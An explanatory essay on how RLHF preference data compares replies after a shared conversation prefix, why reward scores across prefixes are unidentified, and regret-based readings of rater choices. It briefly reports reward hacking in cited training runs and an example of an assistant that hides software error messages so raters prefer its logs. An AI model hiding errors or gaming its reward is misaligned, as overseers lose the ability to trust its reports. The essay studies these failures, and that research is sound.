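# Preference comparisons that share a conversation history, and the choices between histories they leave out

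## How preference data for assistants is collected

Preference data is a record of which of several answers a person liked better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect a lot of it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a request like "help me word this apology", but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Training an assistant on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

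Suppose a woman types that she has a job offer in another city and must answer by Friday. Two replies appear side by side. Reply A asks what she would miss most if she moved. Reply B is a table of pros and cons covering salary, rent and distance from family. She clicks on A, B disappears, and the conversation continues from A. She writes that she would miss her sister, and two new replies appear under that message. She closes the window after four rounds.

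Each message, whether from her or the assistant, is a turn. The prefix is everything said before the reply being judged. For the first pair of replies it is just her opening message, and for the fourth pair it is seven turns long. A history is a complete course of interaction, which could be this one conversation or several months of daily conversations. The rater is whoever states the preference. Here the rater is also the user, but it is often a paid stranger and sometimes another language model. A shared-prefix comparison is a choice between two replies that follow the same prefix.

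All the ways the conversation could have gone form a conversation tree, with her opening message at the root and a branch for each possible message after it. If each reply would have drawn only one follow-up from her, which is a big simplification, four rounds with two replies each make sixteen possible conversations. The session produces two of them in full, and those two differ only in their last message. In eight of the sixteen, the first reply is the table of pros and cons, and none of these continues past the table in the session.

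### One label or several

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two ways of labelling a conversation with several rounds. Normally the rater reads the earlier rounds without rating them and states a preference only between answers to the last prompt. Sometimes the rater picks an answer at every round, and the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen answer.

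Before training, developers commonly split a conversation with labels at every round into separate prompts, one per round, so the job-offer session becomes four items. The first holds her opening message and the first pair of replies. The second holds her opening message, reply A, her answer about her sister and the second pair of replies, and so on. Training treats the four items as unrelated questions, each with its own prefix. Lambert warns that this unrolling will bias the data unless it is done with care, presumably because one long conversation then counts many times.

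Labelling every round also makes it harder to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. Lambert raises the question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, of whether the same person should do both. People tend to reward agreement with what they have just said, which is a reason to use a separate judge. But the judge would then have to work in real time to keep the conversation from stalling, and Lambert thinks this makes collection over several rounds impractical.

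*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the last-round-only design. Its dataset, which NVIDIA released openly, holds 40,476 comparisons. The prompts come from logs of real people talking to chatbots, and the context before the judged replies averages 3.5 turns, with a standard deviation of 4.1. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, the researchers had other models write new versions of the assistant's earlier turns. A user's second message may therefore respond to an answer that the rater never sees. Three to five raters independently judge each pair on a six-step scale, from one reply being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. They also write a sentence or two of explanation and can mark both replies as invalid.

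*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each conversation had two to four rounds, and the rater chose among four replies in every round. Raters wrote every prompt after the first. The instructions told them to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, to raise something important to them, such as work or religion, and to keep all their prompts related.

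Even when the conversation history is shared, and whatever its length, raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. Replies from current models resemble one another. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies to a prompt in the ordinary way, at least one leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the diverse sets for Community Alignment, with one ordinary reply mixed in at the first round.

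### From choices to a trained assistant

Developers first use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model. They usually take a copy of a language model that already answers questions and retrain it to give a single number for any prompt and reply. For each comparison, they train it to give the reply the rater picked a higher number than the other one. The standard rule for this, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Developers often discard the strength of a preference at this stage. Lambert notes that early work with an eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

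The assistant then writes several replies to each of a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This changes the assistant's policy, its rule for choosing replies. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps training from raising the score at the expense of everything else. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model behind what Lambert treats as the canonical recipe, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the compared pairs.

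Reinforcement learning normally deals with agents whose actions change their situation. A robot that turns left makes its next decision from a new position. In the standard RLHF setup, Lambert explains, each episode is one prompt and one reply, and prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the reply does not determine the next prompt. If an assistant asks the woman what she would miss, it gets a score for the question and the episode ends before she answers. Lambert notes that developers can model a conversation as a longer episode, but he gives the single step as the typical case.

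### Actions, states and trajectories

Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs from preferences had to decide what raters would compare. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, sort the options into preferences over actions, states and trajectories. An action preference compares two moves from the same situation, a state preference compares two situations, and a trajectory preference compares two whole runs, each a sequence of situations and moves.

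Action, state and trajectory preferences differ in how hard they are for the rater to give. An action preference is hard to give if it is supposed to reflect the long run, because the rater would have to know how each action turns out. State preferences are easier because the rater has no actions to compare. Abdelkareem and colleagues consider trajectory preferences easy for an expert to give because the results are visible, and report that they are the most common type in the field. The difficulty shifts to the learning algorithm, which has to work out which of the many steps in a trajectory deserved the credit.

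In RLHF for assistants, the prompt is treated as the state and the reply as the action, so a shared-prefix comparison is an action preference. Calling the reply an action seems fair because training gives it a single score and the user cannot respond until it ends, although replies run to several hundred words and two replies to one prompt are in a sense two short trajectories from a common start. Collecting a state preference would mean asking a user whether she would rather be four rounds into the conversation she had or four rounds into a different one. Collecting a trajectory preference would mean asking her to compare two finished conversations.

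In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) study a learner that shows a pair of options at each step, observes only which one wins, and then moves to a next situation that may depend on the pair. They state that this kind of feedback and comparisons of whole trajectories "are not directly reducible to each other". They also work out how dependence between steps affects regret, the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best fixed policy. If the pair has no effect on what comes next, each situation is a separate small problem. If it does, the main term of the worst-case regret is multiplied by the cube root of the number of steps, so it doubles for an episode of eight steps. The theorem applies to small idealised worlds with one particular definition of a winning option, and it doesn't measure the effect on training a chatbot. Still, standard RLHF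 also treats each situation as a separate problem when it splits a conversation into prompts.

### Why replies to one prompt became the standard

Early work with deep neural networks did compare behaviour that began from different states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person could prefer one clip, call them equally good or say that they could not compare them. The researchers did not assume that they could reset the simulator to any state, so the two clips generally began from different states. They wrote that this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons", but their method could handle it. A choice between two clips could therefore give some information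 about which situation was better to be in.

From 2019 on, developers applied the same idea to language models, first for tasks such as summarising and then for following instructions, and raters compared replies to a given prompt. This is probably partly because text removes the obstacle that Christiano and colleagues had worked around. A developer can give a model the identical prefix twice and get two continuations with almost no extra effort. The rater has less to disentangle when both continuations start from the same text.

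Researchers already favored small comparisons because people could make them quickly. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

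Chat replies take longer to judge than video clips, and preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000 and takes about six weeks to deliver, and says that teams should expect to discard some of the data. The data also works best when the replies come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer has to keep buying more as the model changes. These conditions favour comparisons that raters can judge quickly.

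In HelpSteer3, the average context is 2,638 characters and the average reply is 1,695, so a rater reads about 6,000 characters to compare two replies to the same context. Comparing two separate conversations of the same length, each with its own reply, would mean reading about 8,700 characters, or roughly 44% more. The main obstacle at these lengths is that someone has to hold the second conversation from its first message. A pair of four-round conversations also gives only one label for eight rounds of writing, while labelling every round would give eight. This comparison is crude, since a label on a whole conversation may carry more information than a label on one reply.

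Wang and colleagues report high agreement between raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They calculated this after keeping only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most and dropping any pair where those three differed by more than two steps. The figure therefore measures agreement only among the ratings that remained.

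People sometimes choose differently when they judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use remembered information about them, ten participants judged the same pairs of replies to the same queries twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. Choices that participants had marked as only "slightly better" were unreliable enough that the researchers left them out when they tested models. Comparing two replies to one query side by side is about the easiest version of the task. The results don't show whether people would be more or less consistent when comparing two long conversations, but this much noise gives developers an understandable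 reason to keep asking about single replies.

### Judging by a past and choosing between pasts

A rater who reads the prefix can still judge each reply in light of it. By the fourth pair of replies in the job-offer session, for example, the woman has mentioned her sister, and the assistant may have promised to help her draft an answer to the employer. She can mark down a reply that ignores what she said about her sister or breaks that promise. A reward model that takes the prefix as input can learn to do the same.

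The annotator chose between the question and the table of pros and cons as single replies, before the conversation had continued from either. She was never asked to compare the conversation she had with the four-round conversation that would have begun with the table. If *h* is a conversation history and *x* and *y* are two replies, every item she produced has the form "after *h*, do you prefer *x* or *y*?" None has the form "do you prefer *h* followed by *x*, or *g* followed by *y*?", where *g* is a different history. She may well form a preference between the whole conversations later, but she has no way to record it in the session.

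## What comparisons after a shared prefix leave undetermined

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score that a reward model gives reply *y* after prefix *x*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks *y* over another reply *y′* is

P(*y* over *y′* after *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, if raters pick the question over the table of pros and cons 73% of the time, the question's score must be 1 higher than the table's. We can't learn anything more about the two scores from those choices.

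Now take any rule *c* that assigns a number to each prefix, and add *c*(*x*) to the score of every reply to *x*. The gap between two replies becomes

[*r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y′*) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*),

so every predicted choice stays the same. The added number *c*(*x*) is a prefix constant. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the same short proof and concludes that the zero level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

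The rule *c* can be arbitrary. For example, it could add 1,000 to every reply in conversations that opened with a table and nothing anywhere else. The predicted choices are the same with or without the 1,000, so more comparisons or more careful raters don't help. The usual tests don't catch the difference either. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*, benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a reward model ranks replies to the same prompt in the order people did.

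### Scores without a common scale

Preference comparisons form a graph in which each dot is a reply in its context and each line joins two replies that a rater has compared. Shared-prefix comparisons only join replies with the same prefix, so the graph consists of separate clusters, one per prefix. Within a cluster, the lines determine the gap between any two replies. For example, if one reply is 1 ahead of a second, and the second is 2 ahead of a third, the first is 3 ahead of the third. No lines join different clusters, so a different constant could be added to all the scores in each cluster without affecting any comparison. Showing raters four replies per round, as the Community Alignment dataset did, adds dots and lines to each cluster but does not join the clusters.

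The Bradley–Terry model doesn't always have this problem. Chatbot arenas, where visitors vote between replies from two models, use it to give each *model* a score. Each model answers many visitors and meets many opponents, so the votes connect it to the rest. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on the French arena Compar:IA, therefore has only one free constant, which it removes by making the scores sum to zero. Comparing replies to different prefixes would connect the clusters in the same way. In simulations with a reward model as the rater, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports better results from such comparisons than from the standard kind.

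### Counting the missing comparisons

Suppose the job-offer session had run for five rounds instead of four, again with two replies per round and only one possible follow-up from the woman to each reply. The tree would then have 2⁵ = 32 finished conversations, which makes 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 possible pairs to compare.

| Round in which the two conversations first differ | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256 |
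| 2 | 128 |
| 3 | 64 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 16 |

Only the 16 pairs in the bottom row, about 3% of the total, share a prefix up to the last reply. More than half of the pairs diverge at the assistant's first reply.

A real session covers just one of the 16. It yields five comparisons, but four of them are between unfinished conversations.

The figure of 496 overstates how much is missing. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and raters judge each pair often enough to pin down the probability, 31 well-chosen pairs are enough to link all 32 conversations and put them on one scale. Sixteen of those can be the shared-prefix pairs from the last round. The other 15 have to compare conversations with different prefixes, and no number of shared-prefix comparisons can replace them. Real users can write anything, so the real tree is much bigger. People's preferences between long conversations also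 may not fit on a single scale, and then a developer couldn't work out the remaining pairs from 31 of them.

### Two sets of values that fit the same choices

In a shortened version of the conversation, only one more reply follows the question (A) or the table (B). After the question, the assistant either drafts a letter to the employer (A1) or suggests calling the sister first (A2). After the table, it recommends either taking the job (B1) or asking for more money (B2). Here are two possible sets of values for the four finished conversations.

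| Finished conversation | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 4 |
| A2 | 0 | 3 |
| B1 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 3 | 0 |

In both sets, A1 is 1 higher than A2 and B1 is 1 higher than B2, so both predict that a rater comparing the two endings of either conversation will pick the first 73% of the time. Even data from a million raters making these two choices would fit both sets equally well.

The two sets imply opposite first replies. In the first set, the assistant should open with the table, since even the worse conversation after the table (3) scores higher than the better one after the question (1). In the second set, it should open with the question. The second set is the first with a prefix constant of +3 after A and −3 after B. If a developer could ask raters to choose between A1 and B1, raters would pick B1 95% of the time under the first set and A1 95% of the time under the second,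 so a few answers would probably be enough to tell which set is right.

The session does include a direct choice between A and B. Suppose raters pick A 73% of the time, which puts A one point above B. If they judge only the reply in front of them, and a conversation's value is the sum of its replies' scores, then both conversations that begin with A gain a point relative to those that begin with B. The table still wins under the first set, by 4 to 2, and the question still wins under the second, by 5 to 1. The early choice can determine which of them wins only if the raters already had the endings in mind when they made it.

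### One reply or a whole conversation

Prefix constants do no harm when the assistant answers only once, because the user supplies the prompt and the assistant cannot move to one with a higher constant. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) train a model to write the next reply in counselling conversations. The model writes 16 replies to each conversation, and the training signal for each reply is its score minus the average score of the 16. A constant that adds 5 to all 16 scores also adds 5 to the average, so the training signal does not change.

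Methods that don't subtract a group average arrive at the same place. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives reply *y* a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β),

where *p*₀ is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding *c*(*x*) multiplies the weight of every reply to *x* by the same factor, exp(*c*(*x*) / β), and that factor disappears when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

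The situation changes when a developer trains an assistant on whole conversations using a score for each reply. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) sets out the common formulation, in which the assistant maximises the sum of its rewards over all turns, with later rewards discounted. Leaving the discount aside, prefix constants change the total for a conversation by

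*c*(*x*₁) + *c*(*x*₂) + … + *c*(*x*ₜ),

where *x*₁ is the user's opening message and each later prefix contains the assistant's own earlier replies. The assistant has no control over the first term, but it influences all the others. Training can therefore push it towards prefixes that happen to have high constants, although no rater ever said that those prefixes were better places to be. In the example, one set of constants teaches the assistant to open with the question and the other teaches it to open with the table, from identical data.

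Baldo and colleagues also trained a model over several turns of conversation with a simulated user. Unless such a run samples a group of replies at every turn, it has to compare scores given after different prefixes. Their reward model for counselling is a Bradley–Terry model, so those scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each prefix. They report that training over several turns did not prevent reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while quality on an outside benchmark falls. Reward hacking also occurred in their single-reply runs, where the prefix constants cancel exactly, so other flaws in the reward model can cause it on their own. These runs don't show whether the constants made it worse.

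Even a constant that is the same for every prefix can distort training if conversations vary in length. Adding 2 to every score raises the total for a ten-reply conversation by 20 and for a three-reply conversation by 6, so training an assistant on the sum rewards it for keeping people talking. Subtracting 2 rewards it for wrapping up sooner. Since the zero level of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, which of these happens is more or less an accident. Averaging the scores over the turns removes this problem but leaves the constants that differ between prefixes.

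There is a way of altering rewards that does cancel over a whole conversation. It is called potential-based shaping, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit it to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Choose a number Φ(*x*) for every prefix, with Φ = 0 for a finished conversation. Whenever the conversation moves from prefix *x* to prefix *x′*, add γΦ(*x′*) − Φ(*x*) to the reward, where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 1 the additions over a conversation are

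[Φ(*x*₂) − Φ(*x*₁)] + [Φ(*x*₃) − Φ(*x*₂)] + … + [0 − Φ(*x*ₜ)] = −Φ(*x*₁).

Each number in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remainder depends only on the opening message, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same cancellation works with a discount.

Shaping can add 3 to both endings after the question by setting Φ to −3 for the prefix that contains the question. The last reply then gains 3, but the question loses 3, because asking it moves the conversation into that prefix. A prefix constant adds the 3 at the end without subtracting it anywhere else. Prefix constants would also be harmless if they added up to the same total along every path through the tree, but shared-prefix comparisons don't ensure that they do.

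### What comparisons of whole conversations would settle

Skalse and colleagues work out, for several kinds of data, which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Their idealised setting has finitely many situations, and raters apply the same logistic rule to the total reward of whatever they are comparing. If raters compare complete trajectories, the data determines the reward function except for rewards in situations that can never arise and potential-based shaping in which Φ is the same for every starting point.

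Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate this in terms of totals. The choice probabilities determine the total value of every trajectory up to a single constant, because σ is one-to-one and each probability therefore gives the exact difference between two totals. Once one total is fixed, these differences determine the rest. Adding the same constant to every total changes every policy's expected total by that amount, so the best policy doesn't change. For the 32 finished conversations, one constant would remain free if any two could be compared, but 16 remain free when only conversations that share everything up to the last reply are compared.

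Whole-trajectory comparisons still don't show how the reward is divided among the replies. This doesn't affect which policy is best, since shaping only moves reward between steps of the same conversation. Skalse and colleagues show that raters could determine the reward of every step if they also compared fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, though it is hard to see how a rater would make that last comparison.

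These results depend on raters being inconsistent, because how often a rater picks the better trajectory, say 73% of the time, reveals how much better it is. A rater who always picks it reveals only the order. The size of the difference matters because the assistant can't be sure how the user will respond. Suppose one reply always leads to a conversation worth 2, and another is equally likely to lead to a conversation worth 0 or one worth 3. The first reply is better on average, 2 against 1.5. If the 3 were a 10, the second would be better, 5 against 2, but a perfectly consistent rater would rank the three conversations in the same order in both cases.

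Real raters are inconsistent for reasons such as tiredness or misreading, which may have nothing to do with how close the two options are. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely follow the logistic rule exactly and that real datasets are finite. The guarantee also assumes that raters see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers the run with the hidden error, and training then teaches the assistant to hide errors. I take the guarantee as the best whole-conversation comparisons could do, and actual data will probably fall well short of it.

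### Where scores across prefixes come from

Infinitely many reward functions fit a set of shared-prefix comparisons equally well, and training returns one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the functions that fit the data the feasible set. They write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary function from this set and treat it as the true reward, without estimating how much loss a wrong choice could cause. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set.

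Under their method, the cautious policy for the two sets of values in the example is to toss a coin between opening with the question and opening with the table. This loses 1.5 on average whichever set is true, whereas always opening with the question loses 3 if the first set is true, and always opening with the table loses 3 if the second is true. If the constants can be any size, the worst possible loss has no limit.

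In practice, the reward model's architecture and starting point determine which of the reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well it learns. Skalse and colleagues similarly observe that when developers use a learned reward in situations very different from those they trained it on, the reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. A reward model uses the same parameters for all prefixes, and it starts out as a language model that already represents a good deal about text. Giving each prefix an unrelated constant would be complicated to learn, and nothing in the data favors it.

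Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that they could predict the average score of a model's replies to a prompt, and used the predictions to choose which model should answer each prompt. They call this predictability "somewhat surprising" and offer two possible explanations. Reward models are usually trained on many prompts with only a few replies each, which may favour a single scale shared across prompts. Some replies, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, so scores for different prompts would have something in common.

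Both explanations seem plausible, but a single scale can still be wrong. For instance, a reward model might score replies higher in conversations about cheerful topics, and no shared-prefix comparison would correct this.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether reward model scores are comparable across prompts. They took 378 single-turn prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four replies that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all 1,512 replies, kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, and averaged the human ratings of those replies. Choosing replies at random would give an average of 2.83, and choosing them by human rating would give 3.73. Choosing them by the scores of six open reward models gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

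Some of that gain comes from ranking replies to the same prompt correctly, which comparisons do teach. To isolate the rest, the researchers had two other language models write twelve more replies to each prompt, and subtracted the average score of those twelve from the scores of the original four. This keeps the order within each prompt and removes most of what is specific to the prompt. The average rating of the selected replies then fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. If the prompt-level part of the scores were noise, removing it should have raised the ratings, so the scores evidently carry some information about which prompts got good replies. Three of the models were trained on ratings, but the other three were trained with the Bradley–Terry objective, which doesn't require any such information.

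The information is incomplete, however. Across prompts, the correlation between a reward model's average score for a prompt's replies and their average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58. About nine tenths of the remaining gap to the best possible selection came from keeping too many replies to some prompts and too few to others, and a tenth came from misordering replies to the same prompt. Part of that gap is unavoidable because only one person rated each reply, and no reward model could predict that person's quirks.

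The reward models seem to do worse on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Hardly any of the variation in its human ratings lies between prompts, yet between 34% and 64% of the variation in the six models' scores does. The models score the replies to some prompts higher overall than the replies to others, where people saw almost no difference. For five of the six models, a score cut-off that kept 30% of the replies in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of the replies in HelpSteer2, so the same score doesn't mean the same thing in both datasets. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions and sources of replies, and the researchers can't separate the effects of these differences.

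Ratings on a fixed scale can supply what comparisons leave out, because a reward model trained to match a rating of 3 is wrong if it outputs 1,003. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on groups of four rated replies, with and without the part of the objective that matches each prompt's average rating. Without it, the larger of their two model sizes ranked replies to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%, but the replies it selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower. The usual benchmark measures only ranking within a prompt, so a developer who relied on it would choose the model with the less trustworthy scale.

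In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 948 replies from real conversations, with the earlier turns included, and labelled each reply positive or negative according to how the user responded. They then measured how often a reward model scored a positive reply above a negative one from a different conversation. Their own model, trained on four levels of user satisfaction, did significantly better than models trained on pairs. The test favoured their model because its training labels came from much the same pipeline as the test labels. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, the same model scored 3.24, within the range of the other six.

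All these tests pool replies from unrelated prompts or conversations. None of them compares a score given after the question with a score given after the table in the same woman's conversation, the comparison that training on whole conversations relies on. Reward models might do better on this comparison, because a bias about the topic or the user would affect both branches equally and cancel. They might also do worse, because the differences between two branches of one conversation are probably smaller than those between a good answer to one stranger and a bad answer to another.

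## Whether a choice between two replies already judges what follows

The woman with the job offer may have chosen the question over the table because she expected a conversation that began with the question to end better. If raters generally choose this way, a choice between two replies is also a choice between the conversations they expect to follow, and shared-prefix comparisons contain much of the information that they seem to leave out.

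### How local choices could add up

In the first set of values for the four finished conversations, the best ending after the question is worth 1 and the best ending after the table is worth 4. With that gap of 3, a rater who compares best endings picks the table 95% of the time. The second set swaps the two values, so she picks the table 5% of the time. Her opening choices would therefore be enough to distinguish the two sets, without anyone reading two finished conversations.

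The opening choice also puts all four conversations on one scale. It gives the gap between A1 and B1, and the later choices give the gaps between A1 and A2 and between B1 and B2. The same works in the five-round tree, where the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices in the first four rounds supply the 15 missing links.

If a reply's score stands for the value of the best conversation that can follow it, the assistant only has to send the highest-scoring reply at each turn and never has to add up scores across turns. Prefix constants, which shift the scores of all replies to the same history equally, also stop mattering. Ending each training episode after one reply, which otherwise looks shortsighted, would then be correct.

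All this depends on the rater forecasting the user's later messages and the assistant's. The woman herself can probably guess how she would react to a question about what she would miss. A paid stranger reading her opening message has much less information, and neither of them knows what the assistant would write in round four.

The rater also has to imagine how the right assistant would continue the conversation. Suppose the two endings after the question are worth 4 and 0, and the two after the table are worth 3 and 2. An assistant that always finds the better ending gets 4 after the question and 3 after the table, so the rater should pick the question 73% of the time. An assistant that chooses its endings at random gets 2 and 2.5 on average, so she should pick the question only 38% of the time. Each forecast is sensible for the assistant it describes. Training makes forecasting harder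 because the labels change the assistant whose behaviour she was forecasting.

A rater choosing between two replies is also judging what follows only if she cares how the conversation ends. She may just like the warmer message, or find a table easier to read on her phone.

### Two readings of the same click

Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning disagree about what a comparison means. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two models of the rater. In the usual one, which they call partial return, the rater adds up the reward earned within each stretch of behaviour she is shown and tends to prefer the one with the larger sum. For a single reply, that sum is just the reply's immediate merit.

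Under the other model she judges regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The regret of reply *y* after prefix *x* is

*V*\*(*x*) − *Q*\*(*x*, *y*),

where *Q*\*(*x*, *y*) is the expected total reward from sending *y* and making the best choices from then on, and *V*\*(*x*) is that total for the best reply to *x*. Two replies to one prefix share the same *V*\*(*x*), so it cancels, and the rater is really comparing *Q*\* values. This is the foresight defence in symbols.

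Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between summed reward and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but the second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

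Negative regret is called the optimal advantage. The table shows it for the first set of values, counting only the value of the finished conversation.

| Finished conversation | Value | Advantage of the opening | Advantage of the ending | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| A2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| B1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each sum is exactly 4 below the value, so the advantages recover both the order of the conversations and the gaps between them. This holds because the user in the example is predictable. If her replies involve chance, the sum measures how well the assistant chose, leaving out luck.

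In a sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that treating a learned advantage as a reward and summing it over time does no harm if the best option in every situation scores exactly 0. The discount rate then makes no difference either. Comparisons after a shared prefix don't ensure that the best option scores 0, since they leave the prefix constants free. Knox and colleagues recommend the simpler course of picking the highest-scoring option each time. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) similarly argues that preferences based on regret give direct information about the best policy.

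We learn less from the same clicks if we read them as comparisons of summed reward. Knox and colleagues point out that the discount rate drops out of the formula in a one-step comparison, so the labels can't show how much later turns should count.

Knox and colleagues tested which reading fits people better by teaching participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid to its destination while avoiding sheep. Every gain and loss was stated in dollars. The participants played the game and then compared pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model had a prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means it gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% and 50%. The advantage is modest, but it shows that people considered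 what would happen after the clip. When two clips earned similar rewards, people tended to prefer the one that left the van better placed.

Participants had a good chance to look ahead in the game because they knew the rules and had practised, although the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to work out. Someone rating a conversation about a job offer has not practised it or been told what each ending is worth.

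Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the rating interface can influence which they judge. If so, a developer could easily try asking "which reply would you rather continue from?" instead of "which reply is better?" and get somewhat different data.

### A gamble that paid off

The two readings can imply opposite choices when outcomes depend on chance. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a risky action and a safe one. The risky action leads to a good result 10% of the time and a bad one 90%. The safe action always gives 0 and is the better choice.

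Gao and colleagues' dataset has four comparisons between completed runs. A winning gamble is preferred to the safe option in two of them and to a losing gamble in another, and the safe option is preferred to a losing gamble in the fourth. Every label is correct about the outcomes. But when a summed-reward model fits these labels, it spreads the credit for a win over the whole run, including the decision to gamble. Two comparisons favour gambling over playing safe and only one favours playing safe, so the model scores the gamble higher. They confirm this in an experiment. To correct it, they make the reward for each action depend on what happened afterwards, then average over likely futures.

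Suppose a gamble wins 10% of the time, and that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and the safe option 0. The gamble is then worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. If the probability of picking an option is a logistic function of the difference in value, a rater who judges the outcome picks a winning gamble over the safe option 73% of the time. A rater who judges the decision picks the safe option 69% of the time, even after seeing the gamble win.

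In the job-offer conversation, the gamble could be advising the woman to bluff about a rival offer. A rater who sees a finished conversation in which the bluff worked may reward bad advice. Comparing single replies has the advantage that the lucky result can't fool the rater, although the rater still has to know that the bluff usually fails.

### Regret as a training objective for language models

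Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, bring the regret reading to language models. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, trains a model directly on compared pairs. The score for a step *y* after prefix *x* is its negative regret,

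α [log(π\*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)) − *D*],

where π\* is the best policy, *p*₀ is the starting model and α is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. *D* measures how far the policy that wrote the rest of the text departs from the best policy in the steps after *y*. During training, the model being trained stands in for π\*.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of training on pairs without a reward model, uses only the first term. Kim and colleagues argue that DPO therefore treats the compared replies as if the model in training had written them. In practice other models often write them, and a step that looks promising when a strong model continues from it may not help a weak one. *D* corrects for this. Kim and colleagues also prove that if a prefix adds the same constant to the value of every reply, that constant cancels out of regret.

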